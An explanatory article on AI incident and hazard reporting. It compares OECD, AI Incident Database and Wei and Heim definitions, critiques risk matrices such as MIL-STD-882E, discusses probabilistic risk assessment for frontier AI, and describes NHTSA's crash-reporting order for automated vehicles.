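# Structured formats for reporting AI incidents and hazards

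## What AI incident and hazard reports contain

An AI incident report records an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or came close to causing it. Companies file these reports with regulators, members of the public send them to open databases, and some monitoring services compile them automatically from the news. Every reporting format specifies which events count, which facts the reporter supplies and in what units, and who can read the report. AI reporting has no common rules on these points, so readers can rarely compare two reports or combine two totals.

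Whether a near miss counts as an incident or a hazard depends on the reporting format. In a case that reached the news in August 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi approaching an intersection in San Francisco narrowly missed a toddler in the crosswalk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and sorts them with language models. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) lists the event as a hazard because no actual harm occurred. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of press reports and public submissions, use a definition of incident that includes near harms.

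The two bodies also differ in what they include in a single record. AIID's editors tie each entry to a specific event or traceable episode, whereas the OECD's record combines the near-collision with news of Waymo's expansion to Munich and Washington, D.C. The OECD record's fields give the industry, the affected group (children), the type of harm ("other") and the task the system performs. Explaining why the car came so close requires other facts, such as its speed, sensor data and software version.

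### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the OECD's definitions after a survey of more than 30 laws, standards and frameworks. An AI incident, in their terms, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must fall into one of four groups:

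- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if not for a safeguard or luck.

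The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The harm need only be alleged, since the editors do not rule on every factual claim in their sources. The database puts harms that have yet to occur or be detected in a separate class of "issues". One example from the database is the discovery that small changes to street signs can fool a machine-learning system, which is not an incident until someone exploits the weakness.

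Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a four-level scale. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a "situation" once the system operates in an outside environment where that condition matters. The next two levels are near misses and harm events, and only these count as incidents.

| What has happened | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | AI Incident Database | Wei and Heim |
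|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists, but no event has followed | Hazard | Issue | Hazard or situation |
| An event nearly caused harm | Hazard | Incident | Incident (near miss) |
| An event caused harm | Incident | Incident | Incident (harm event) |

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that in aviation, an "accident" involves serious damage or casualties, and an "incident" is a precursor or near miss. An aviation incident is therefore often what the OECD would call a hazard.

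Including near misses, the middle row of the table, could increase any total by a very large factor. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Whether AI follows similar proportions is an open question.

The OECD's hazard category also covers much more than near misses. Its *Uber and Wayve Prepare to Launch AI-Powered Robotaxis in London* (2026) classes a planned launch as a hazard because the service could later lead to harm. A business announcement and a toddler's narrow escape therefore each count as one hazard.

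### Severity and the two meanings of "tier"

Severity is how bad the harm was or could have been. Perset and Aranda divide it into grades. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Hazards have their own "serious" grade. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction set the threshold for seriousness and note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

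In the same paper, risk combines severity with probability. Reporters seldom know either exactly, so some formats let them choose a range, called a bin, such as "one to ten times a year", instead of giving a figure.

Many reporting rules sort events into tiers, where "tier" can mean a grade of severity. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the deadline for a report depends on the kind of harm. The word can also mean a class of system or developer, based on what a model can do, who has access to it, or how large the company is. California's SB 53, for instance, places duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk tier" in the second sense when it recommends closer monitoring of systems with a higher risk classification.

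If tiers grade systems, an operator knows its system's tier in advance and can keep the logs that a report will need, whereas the severity of an event emerges only afterwards, sometimes after a long investigation. A rise in "top-tier" reports would mean worse events if tiers grade severity, but it could just mean more systems above the threshold if tiers grade systems. The San Francisco near miss would rank near the bottom of most severity scales, yet a rule that put driverless cars in a high tier could still make it reportable.

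### Three tests of comparability

To compare reports or add them up, people need a format in which different reporters code the same event the same way, counts can be converted into rates, and categories keep their meaning over time.

A schema, which is a fixed list of fields and the values allowed in each, is the usual tool for getting reporters to agree, but it does not guarantee agreement. One schema in the AI Incident Database has a field called "Harm nearly missed?". Coders most often entered unclear or unknown (44 incidents), followed by harm (41) and near miss (15). Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The database hosts several classification schemes for this reason, and none of them covers the full database.

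Researchers often measure agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of events that two coders classify alike, and p_e is the share they would classify alike by chance. If they agree on 80% of events and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

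Coders have to agree on what counts as one incident before they can agree on its category. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures that merges records from three public databases, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. Later lawsuits, fines and recalls are part of the original incident. The language model that groups the records is instructed to keep them separate when a match is uncertain, because a wrong merge would remove an incident from the data, whereas a missed one only leaves a duplicate.

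An incident rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which events could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks run. Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, air fatalities have fallen 81-fold since 1970 after adjustment for passenger miles. AI databases built from news lack a measure of exposure. In May 2026, the front page of the OECD monitor showed about 15,355 incidents and hazards, with a note that incidents had declined as a share of all AI news even as they seemed to attract more attention. That share depends on what journalists cover, so it cannot show whether AI systems have become safer per use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly describes its results as patterns of proportional media coverage.

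The numerator of an incident rate is just as unsettled, because one entry can cover several events. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* listing groups 13 robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026 as one incident, and at least 19 illegal passings of stopped school buses as another. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025) combines noise and erratic driving in San Francisco with a school-bus violation in Atlanta. Even with perfect mileage data, the construction-zone rate would be 13 times higher if an analyst counted vehicles instead of entries.

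Pooling databases does not solve the problem either. AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker consists of AIID records with new labels. Adding the three totals together would therefore count many events more than once.

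Stability over time is harder to achieve because the technology keeps changing. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technical method. If its designers had finished it before the invention of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, most current incidents would be classified as "other". Revising the categories would fix that, but the results would no longer be comparable with earlier years. The AI Incident Database (AIID) faces a similar trade-off because its rules for accepting reports expand as new cases arrive. A change in its yearly totals may partly reflect a change in the rules.

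### What the reports are for

Existing templates, including the OECD's 29 criteria for a common report, differ considerably in the technical information they cover. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of consensus about what incident reports are for.

Finding the cause of an event takes the most detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough for broad classification but not for causal analysis. In the school-bus cases, for example, a news report in the AI Incident Database states that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software, and that the Austin school district counted five violations in November, after earlier updates meant to solve the problem. Waymo said that none of the events involved a collision. To learn why the earlier updates failed,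 an investigator would need the software version and driving log for each time a vehicle passed a school bus, which a single entry for "at least 19" events cannot hold.

Spotting trends has nearly the opposite requirements. A few fields are enough if reporters fill them in for every event, in the same way each year, and if someone also collects data on exposure.

An authority deciding whether to intervene most needs to know quickly who is in danger, whether the harm is still spreading and whom to call. It can learn the root cause later. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, in which the company sends a short early notice and amends it as it investigates. Reports of near misses allow action before anyone is harmed, but AI frameworks differ on whether to include them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two established precedents.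 The Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle.

To help hold firms accountable, a report must name the developer and the operator, include evidence that connects the system to the harm, and reach someone with the power to act on it. Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state data breach laws, which found that mandatory reports to attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The laws' definitions also affected what companies reported. Where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

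Finally, insurers price risk from expected loss, which is the frequency of events multiplied by their average cost. They need data on exposure and the monetary loss from each event, which are often unnecessary for investigating causes.

The purposes of reporting can conflict. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, since a company that expects a fine has little reason to report voluntarily. They suggest building separate systems for different goals.

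### The seven design dimensions of Wei and Heim

Wei and Heim's framework describes an AI incident reporting system by seven design choices. They derived it from nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
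| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave several features of the reporting system unspecified. Wei and Heim coded 30 academic and policy articles on seven dimensions of incident reporting, and only three articles addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not mention anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory.

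The choices also depend on one another, as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System illustrates. It collects voluntary reports to learn about safety problems, and NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. Staff remove identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA's railway programme on the same model attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part more readily, because developers compete strongly and have been reluctant to share technical data.

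The framework deliberately omits the operational details of the reporting forms. None of its seven dimensions covers exposure, so a regulator could settle all of them and still collect counts that nobody can convert into rates.

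## Sorting hazards by likelihood and consequence

A hazard that has not yet caused harm has no event count, so anyone who reports it must estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The usual format for these estimates is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bins along one side and consequence bins along the other. Each cell carries a rating such as "High" or "Medium". (Databases that rate severity after an event have no need of the likelihood side.)

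According to Pickering in *Risk matrices*, practitioners use the ratings to describe the risk from a hazard, rank hazards for action, justify proposals and show that a control has reduced a risk. Risk matrices are common far outside AI. An article in the oil-industry journal JPT reports that a search of one database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" returned 527 papers.

### The military standard MIL-STD-882E

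One of the best-known matrices is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers military hardware and software from design to disposal. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists a revision, Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, but the figures below are from the 2012 text.

The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. Assessors first choose a severity category for the mishap. A mishap needs to meet only one of a category's criteria, which cover environmental damage as well as the two shown here.

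| Severity category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10m or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1m to under $10m |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to under $1m |
| Negligible (4) | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

They then choose a probability level and read the risk level from the grid.

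| Probability level | Example values | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
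| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard in the top left cell has the code 1A. A sixth level, "Eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, and the standard does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach it. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

The example values come from an optional appendix. The mandatory text defines the levels in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for Occasional, and gives one number, that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense prefers representative data where they exist. Programmes may adopt their own definitions with formal approval, provided they document any numbers they use. "Remote" may therefore mean different things in different programmes,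 and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which meaning applies.

The appendix deals with exposure, which Wei and Heim's seven dimensions leave out. Its examples of a denominator include flight hours, missile firings and the life of one item, and it says users should define the size of the fleet. Fleet size matters because a mishap with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over the life of one vehicle will happen about ten times in a fleet of 10,000.

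For software, assessors first combine severity not with likelihood but with how much control the software has, which depends on its autonomy, its authority over the system and the backups around it. The result determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do. After that work, the appendix suggests rating a software defect by the number of independent safeguards that remain between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. An assessor can count safeguards without any failure data, but the count means little if one fault can disable several of them.

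### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible accident into a chain of steps and estimates the likelihood of each step and the severity of the outcome. Engineers developed it for fields such as nuclear power and aerospace. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a framework for general-purpose AI, with a spreadsheet workbook that assessors fill in.

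Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky domains, its affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they write scenarios describing how the system could lead to harm. Some scenarios start from a failure, while in others the system does something harmful very well, as when a model's planning skill makes a new scam effective.

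Each scenario gets one of six harm severity levels. Measured in deaths, the levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million, and parallel scales cover money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage. MIL-STD-882E puts all of these death tolls in one category, Catastrophic, so the AI framework is far better at distinguishing a fatal accident from a global disaster. However, its levels get wider as severity increases, from a 20-fold range of deaths in the lowest level to a range of about 140-fold in the fifth.

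The likelihood levels run from 8 (1 in 10 or more) down to 0, mostly in tenfold steps. The published scale has a gap between level 1, which stops at 1 in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at 1 in a trillion, so no level covers odds of 1 in a billion. A few of the everyday examples, meant to help assessors judge small probabilities, are also at the wrong level. Throwing double six three times in a row illustrates level 6 (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100), but the true odds are 1 in 46,656, which is level 4. Four of a kind in poker illustrates level 4 but, at about 1 in 4,165, belongs in level 5. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the dice example could be wrong by a factor of about 50 or more.

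To estimate the likelihood of a whole scenario, assessors multiply conditional probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, the product is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, which is level 5. Testing can provide evidence for the probability of a step. For example, if testers bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence for how likely a user is to get past the safeguards. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If three estimates are each three times too low, the product is 27 times too low, and the scenario is rated one or two levels too low.

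Much of the framework's value is in the records behind the ratings. For every scenario, assessors write down:

- the steps of the causal chain
- the key assumptions and the reasons for them
- the quality and relevance of the evidence
- known uncertainties and possible biases
- how far the result would change if a critical assumption changed

They also record the system's version, their level of access to it, its safeguards, and the period the probabilities cover, such as one year or five. A later reader can then find the assumptions behind a rating and check whether they still hold for a new version.

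The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and collects the results in a report card. The card shows the highest risk level of any scenario for each group of system characteristics, and the highest level overall as a summary of the assessment. Assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that remains. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average could hide the worst scenario.

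The maximum is a poor basis for comparing systems, though. One scenario at level 6 gives the same maximum as fifty. Examining more scenarios can raise the maximum but not lower it, so a carefully studied system may look more dangerous than a neglected one. A tally of the scenarios in each cell and a code for the depth of the assessment help with this. At publication, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and the reported feedback came from expert reviewers.

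### What a matrix can and cannot rank

The mathematical case against risk matrices comes mainly from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, which he calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

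A matrix with tenfold bins on both axes can produce the last of these errors, even for two hazards whose probabilities and losses are known exactly.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Likelihood bin | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Loss if it happens | $90m | $11m |
| Consequence bin | $10m to $100m | $10m to $100m |
| Expected yearly loss (probability × loss) | $0.81m | $0.12m |
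| Expected losses possible in the same cell | $0.01m to $1m | $0.1m to $10m |

Hazard B falls in a worse cell than A because it is in a higher likelihood bin and the same consequence bin, although its expected loss is nearly seven times smaller. An analyst who gave extra weight to very large losses would object even more strongly to this ranking, since A's loss is also larger. The ranking is reversed because A is just below a likelihood boundary and B is just above it, while their losses share a consequence bin despite an eightfold difference.

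*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this error risk inversion. It repeats an example from Cox in which the hazards are fuel leaks and the matrix comes from MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard.

The last row of the table shows why so few pairs are comparable. On a tenfold grid, each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, because probability and loss can each vary tenfold within it. The ranges of neighbouring cells therefore overlap. A reader can be sure which of two hazards has the higher expected loss only if their cells are at least two steps apart, adding steps up in likelihood or consequence and subtracting steps down.

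Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises the three conditions, or axioms, behind Cox's theorem on matrices:

- Every risk in the highest category is quantitatively larger than every risk in the lowest (weak consistency).
- Risks of the same size have the same colour, as far as possible (consistent colouring).
- A small change in probability or impact does not move a risk straight from the highest category to the lowest, or back (betweenness).

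MIL-STD-882E meets the first condition reasonably well if its example probabilities and dollar thresholds are taken at face value. The smallest expected loss in any High cell is $10,000, and the largest in any Low cell is just under $1,000. Ratings in the middle of the grid follow expected loss much less closely. A $10m loss with a probability of two in a million has an expected loss of $20 and rates Serious, while a $9m loss with a probability of nine in 10,000 has an expected loss of $8,100, about 400 times as much, and rates only Medium. Most of this inconsistency comes from the Remote level, which spans a factor of 1,000 in probability, while the levels above it each span a factor of ten. Hazards A and B would both rate High, so the standard's risk levels would not distinguish them, and its more detailed codes (1C for A and 1B for B) would put them in the wrong order.

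The problem is worse when likely harms tend to be small and unlikely harms large. Cox shows that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. If every pair on a company's list looked like A and B, the matrix would rank every pair backwards, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly. Eight to Late (2009) points out that likelihood and harm are often related this way in practice. AI hazards may well follow the same pattern, with many minor errors and a few possible catastrophes, but nobody can confirm this without the missing frequency data.

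The categories can also misdirect spending. A control that cuts a hazard's probability from 0.09 to 0.011, about an eightfold reduction, leaves its cell unchanged, whereas one that cuts it from 0.011 to 0.009 improves the rating. A manager seeking a better rating would fund the second control. Cox concludes that the categories cannot be used to allocate resources effectively, and notes that the inputs are also subjective, so different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

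### The case for matrices

Defenders of risk matrices mostly argue from practice. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) writes that, in his experience, a matrix gives timely results in a workshop, keeps participants on track and directs decision-makers to the highest priorities. He says the discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating, and accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

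Julian Talbot also objects that critics test badly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use with them. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people take the drug. The objection applies to some extent to the figure of less than 10%, since real hazards are not random draws and many lists contain a few that clearly stand out. It applies less to the example of A and B, where the inputs are exact and the matrix still ranks the two in the wrong order. Neither side has much evidence from outcomes. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

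Bins are also particularly useful for incident reporting because they require little data and protect confidential figures. An engineer who cannot defend a probability of 0.004 may be able to defend "between 0.001 and 0.01". A company may refuse to publish that a safeguard failed seven times last year but agree to report "one to ten times". It could also give the exact number to a regulator and publish only the bin.

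A matrix is therefore a reasonable way to pick the obviously serious hazards out of a long list, but not to rank the rest. Adding up ratings from several companies also makes little sense, because the sum of two "Mediums" has no defined value.

### Repairs

Several changes to the matrix remove some of the errors and keep most of the convenience. The simplest is to replace words with numbers on a logarithmic scale, in which each bin is the same multiple of the one before. Readers can then work out the range of expected loss in each cell and see which comparisons are safe. If each bin spans a factor of b, the expected loss in each cell spans a factor of b². Halving the width of tenfold bins on the logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 3.2, reduces each cell's range from a hundredfold to tenfold. Hazards A and B then fall in cells that both cover expected losses from $0.1m to $1m, so the matrix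 ranks them equally instead of in the wrong order. Narrower bins require more precise estimates from reporters.

When an estimate is too uncertain for one bin, the reporter can give an interval that covers several. Wisakanto and colleagues allow more than one pair of severity and likelihood levels for a scenario that could unfold in different ways. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) bases a framework for public hazard warnings on probabilistic forecasts of severity or impact. Its motivation includes perverse warning outcomes and the lack of objective ways to check warnings afterwards. Such checks require outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and a very rare AI hazard may produce none for years.

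Stating the exposure is just as important, because "one in a million" could mean per task, per user or per year. If a system performs 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million tasks means about ten failures a day.

The last repair is to grade the evidence, which would show readers whether a bin is based on counted events, tests in which no events occurred, comparison with another system, or judgement alone. MIL-STD-882E includes related guidance for software, under which assessors should treat insufficient evidence as a risk in itself.

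With all of these changes, the entry for hazard A might list a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 per year for one named system, a loss of $10m to $100m, an expected loss of $10,000 to $1m a year, and "expert judgement" as the basis. The entry is still vague, but a second analyst could compare it with other entries or revise it.

### The evidence behind a rare-event bin

The lowest likelihood bins are easy to choose and very hard to justify. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no harmful event. The event may still be possible, so the useful question is how large its probability p could be. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

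(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without an event, p could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To claim "below one in a million", the threshold for Improbable in MIL-STD-882E, testers need about three million trials without an event. If one event occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials.

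These figures hold only if someone notices every event. If monitoring catches only half of them, the number of trials needed doubles to six million. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A million slight variations on one prompt provide far less information than a million unrelated tasks, and tests on an old version are weak evidence about a new one that behaves differently.

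Industries with even stricter targets supplement trials with calculations that combine the failure rates of components. Wisakanto and colleagues mention an aviation requirement that catastrophic failure have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. But if two safeguards each fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and fail independently, both will fail less than once in a million demands. Testers can check each safeguard with about 3,000 trials.

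AI developers can use this shortcut only in part. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern neural network does not divide easily into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid does into generators, lines and breakers. Assessors can still split the events around the model into steps, such as an attempted misuse, a failed filter and a missed alarm. But an attacker who has beaten the filter may also know how to avoid the alarm. The failures are then not independent, and multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.

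### Estimating likelihood for frontier AI

Frontier models make most of these problems harder. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell one very small probability from another, that qualified assessors are scarce, and that estimates for unprecedented events can't be checked against past records. The risk levels their framework produces may therefore not be fully reproducible. Restricted access to a closed system can weaken an assessment further.

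A system that fails a capability test may still have the capability, because the testers may not have found the right method. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore treat benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as lower bounds on what a system can do. Placing a hazard in a low-likelihood bin requires an upper bound. The 3/n rule provides one only for the kinds of task that were tested, so it does not cover attacks that nobody tried. Retraining and new releases can also change the behaviour that the testers measured.

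Assessors usually rely on expert judgement to estimate the probability of a real-world step from benchmark results. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters less when the stakes are extreme, since even a probability far below 1% can imply a large expected harm. That is a good reason to investigate such a hazard, but it does not help much with ranking. Two competent teams could plausibly place the same scenario three tenfold bins apart, which would change its expected harm by a factor of 1,000.

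Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe similar difficulties across the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They review each stage of risk management and include estimating severity and likelihood among the areas with open problems. They write that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems, and that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. They cite the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues as part of an emerging effort to apply established methods, but Wisakanto and Mallah are authors of both papers, so the citation is not an outside endorsement. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions.

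For now, a likelihood bin for a rare frontier hazard mostly reflects judgement, and reporters should label it that way. Assessors can use experience to correct the bins for more common failures. The Department of Defense expects this after a system enters service, when mishap reports may show that a risk is higher or lower than assessors thought. The responsible authority must then accept the revised figure.

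## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Road crashes are common and leave damage that people can inspect, so a regulator can ask about each one. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist their drivers. The requirement comes from a Standing General Order, a legal demand for information that continues to apply as new crashes occur. In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind (IIHS, 2026).

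The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay engaged throughout. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver on board still counts as an ADS vehicle.

### Who reports, and how quickly

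The version in force is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers such as Honda and BMW, suppliers such as Bosch, and software developers such as comma.ai. The list had 106 names in May 2026. Individual drivers and owners do not have to report.

A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A company therefore cannot leave out a collision just because the system handed control back two seconds before impact.

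A reportable crash must also involve a physical impact, but not necessarily with the automated vehicle. When a robotaxi brakes sharply and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed to it.

The deadline for reporting a crash depends on the outcome, much as it does in US rules for medical devices. The table compares the current deadlines with those in NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which applied until June 2025. Each row applies only if none of the outcomes in the rows above it occurred.

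| Result of the crash | ADS, now | ADS, 2023 version | Level 2, now | Level 2, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day |
| Air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days | No report | 5 days |
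| Other property damage | Monthly, above a threshold | Monthly | No report | No report |

The threshold in the last row is $1,000 of expected damage. Below that amount, an ADS crash must still be reported if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The rule is meant to exclude cases where another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. Monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month.

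The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from vehicle data, a customer, a news article or a lawsuit. The company must file even if it has not verified the claim. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order does not require companies to report near misses. The Waymo that narrowly missed a toddler in San Francisco hit nothing, so neither reporting deadline applied. Illegally passing a stopped school bus also requires no report unless a crash follows. NHTSA can still investigate such events through complaints and press coverage, but they do not appear in counts of reports filed under the order.

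### What the form records and what companies can withhold

Companies use the same web form for five-day and monthly reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the data, describes fields for the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the road and its surface, the object struck and any police investigation. Other fields record the worst alleged injury, the vehicle's movement before the crash and whether air bags deployed. A free-text narrative describes what happened.

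The companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the name of the automation version
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which its makers designed the system
- the narrative

To claim that information is confidential, a company ticks a box beside the field and sends NHTSA a supporting request. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the words it wants to protect. Properly claimed information stays out of the public file until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request.

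These three fields are among the most useful for finding causes. Without the version name, an outside researcher cannot tell whether a group of similar crashes came before or after a software update. Without the narrative, the researcher may know that a robotaxi struck a cyclist but not which of them turned across the other's path. NHTSA still receives the withheld text, so the restriction affects public analysis much more than enforcement.

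To protect personal privacy, NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. It adds an incident code that lets readers match several reports of the same crash, but if the identification number is missing or wrong, the code can be too.

### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021 and amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged after reviewing 14 public comments and said it was planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

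The amendment abolished the one-day deadline. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that one-day reports had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often began its follow-up several days later. They also note that companies tended to contact NHTSA directly about particularly notable crashes.

Other changes reduced paperwork. Companies no longer file a report for months without crashes, and when a crash involves several companies, usually only one reports it. They update a five-day report only when they have new information for certain fields. NHTSA now expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319 under the earlier approval.

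The most disputed change is the end of tow-away reports for Level 2 vehicles. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the change and argues that NHTSA should be strengthening the programme. A car can be badly damaged without an air bag deploying or anyone going to hospital, and the manufacturer may now never report such a crash to NHTSA. NHTSA defends the change by saying it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations.

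### What the counts contain

NHTSA expects about 9,574 filings a year under the current order:

| Type of filing | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| ADS, five-day reports | 2,810 |
| ADS, monthly reports | 2,615 |
| Level 2, five-day reports | 3,704 |
| Updates to five-day reports | 445 |

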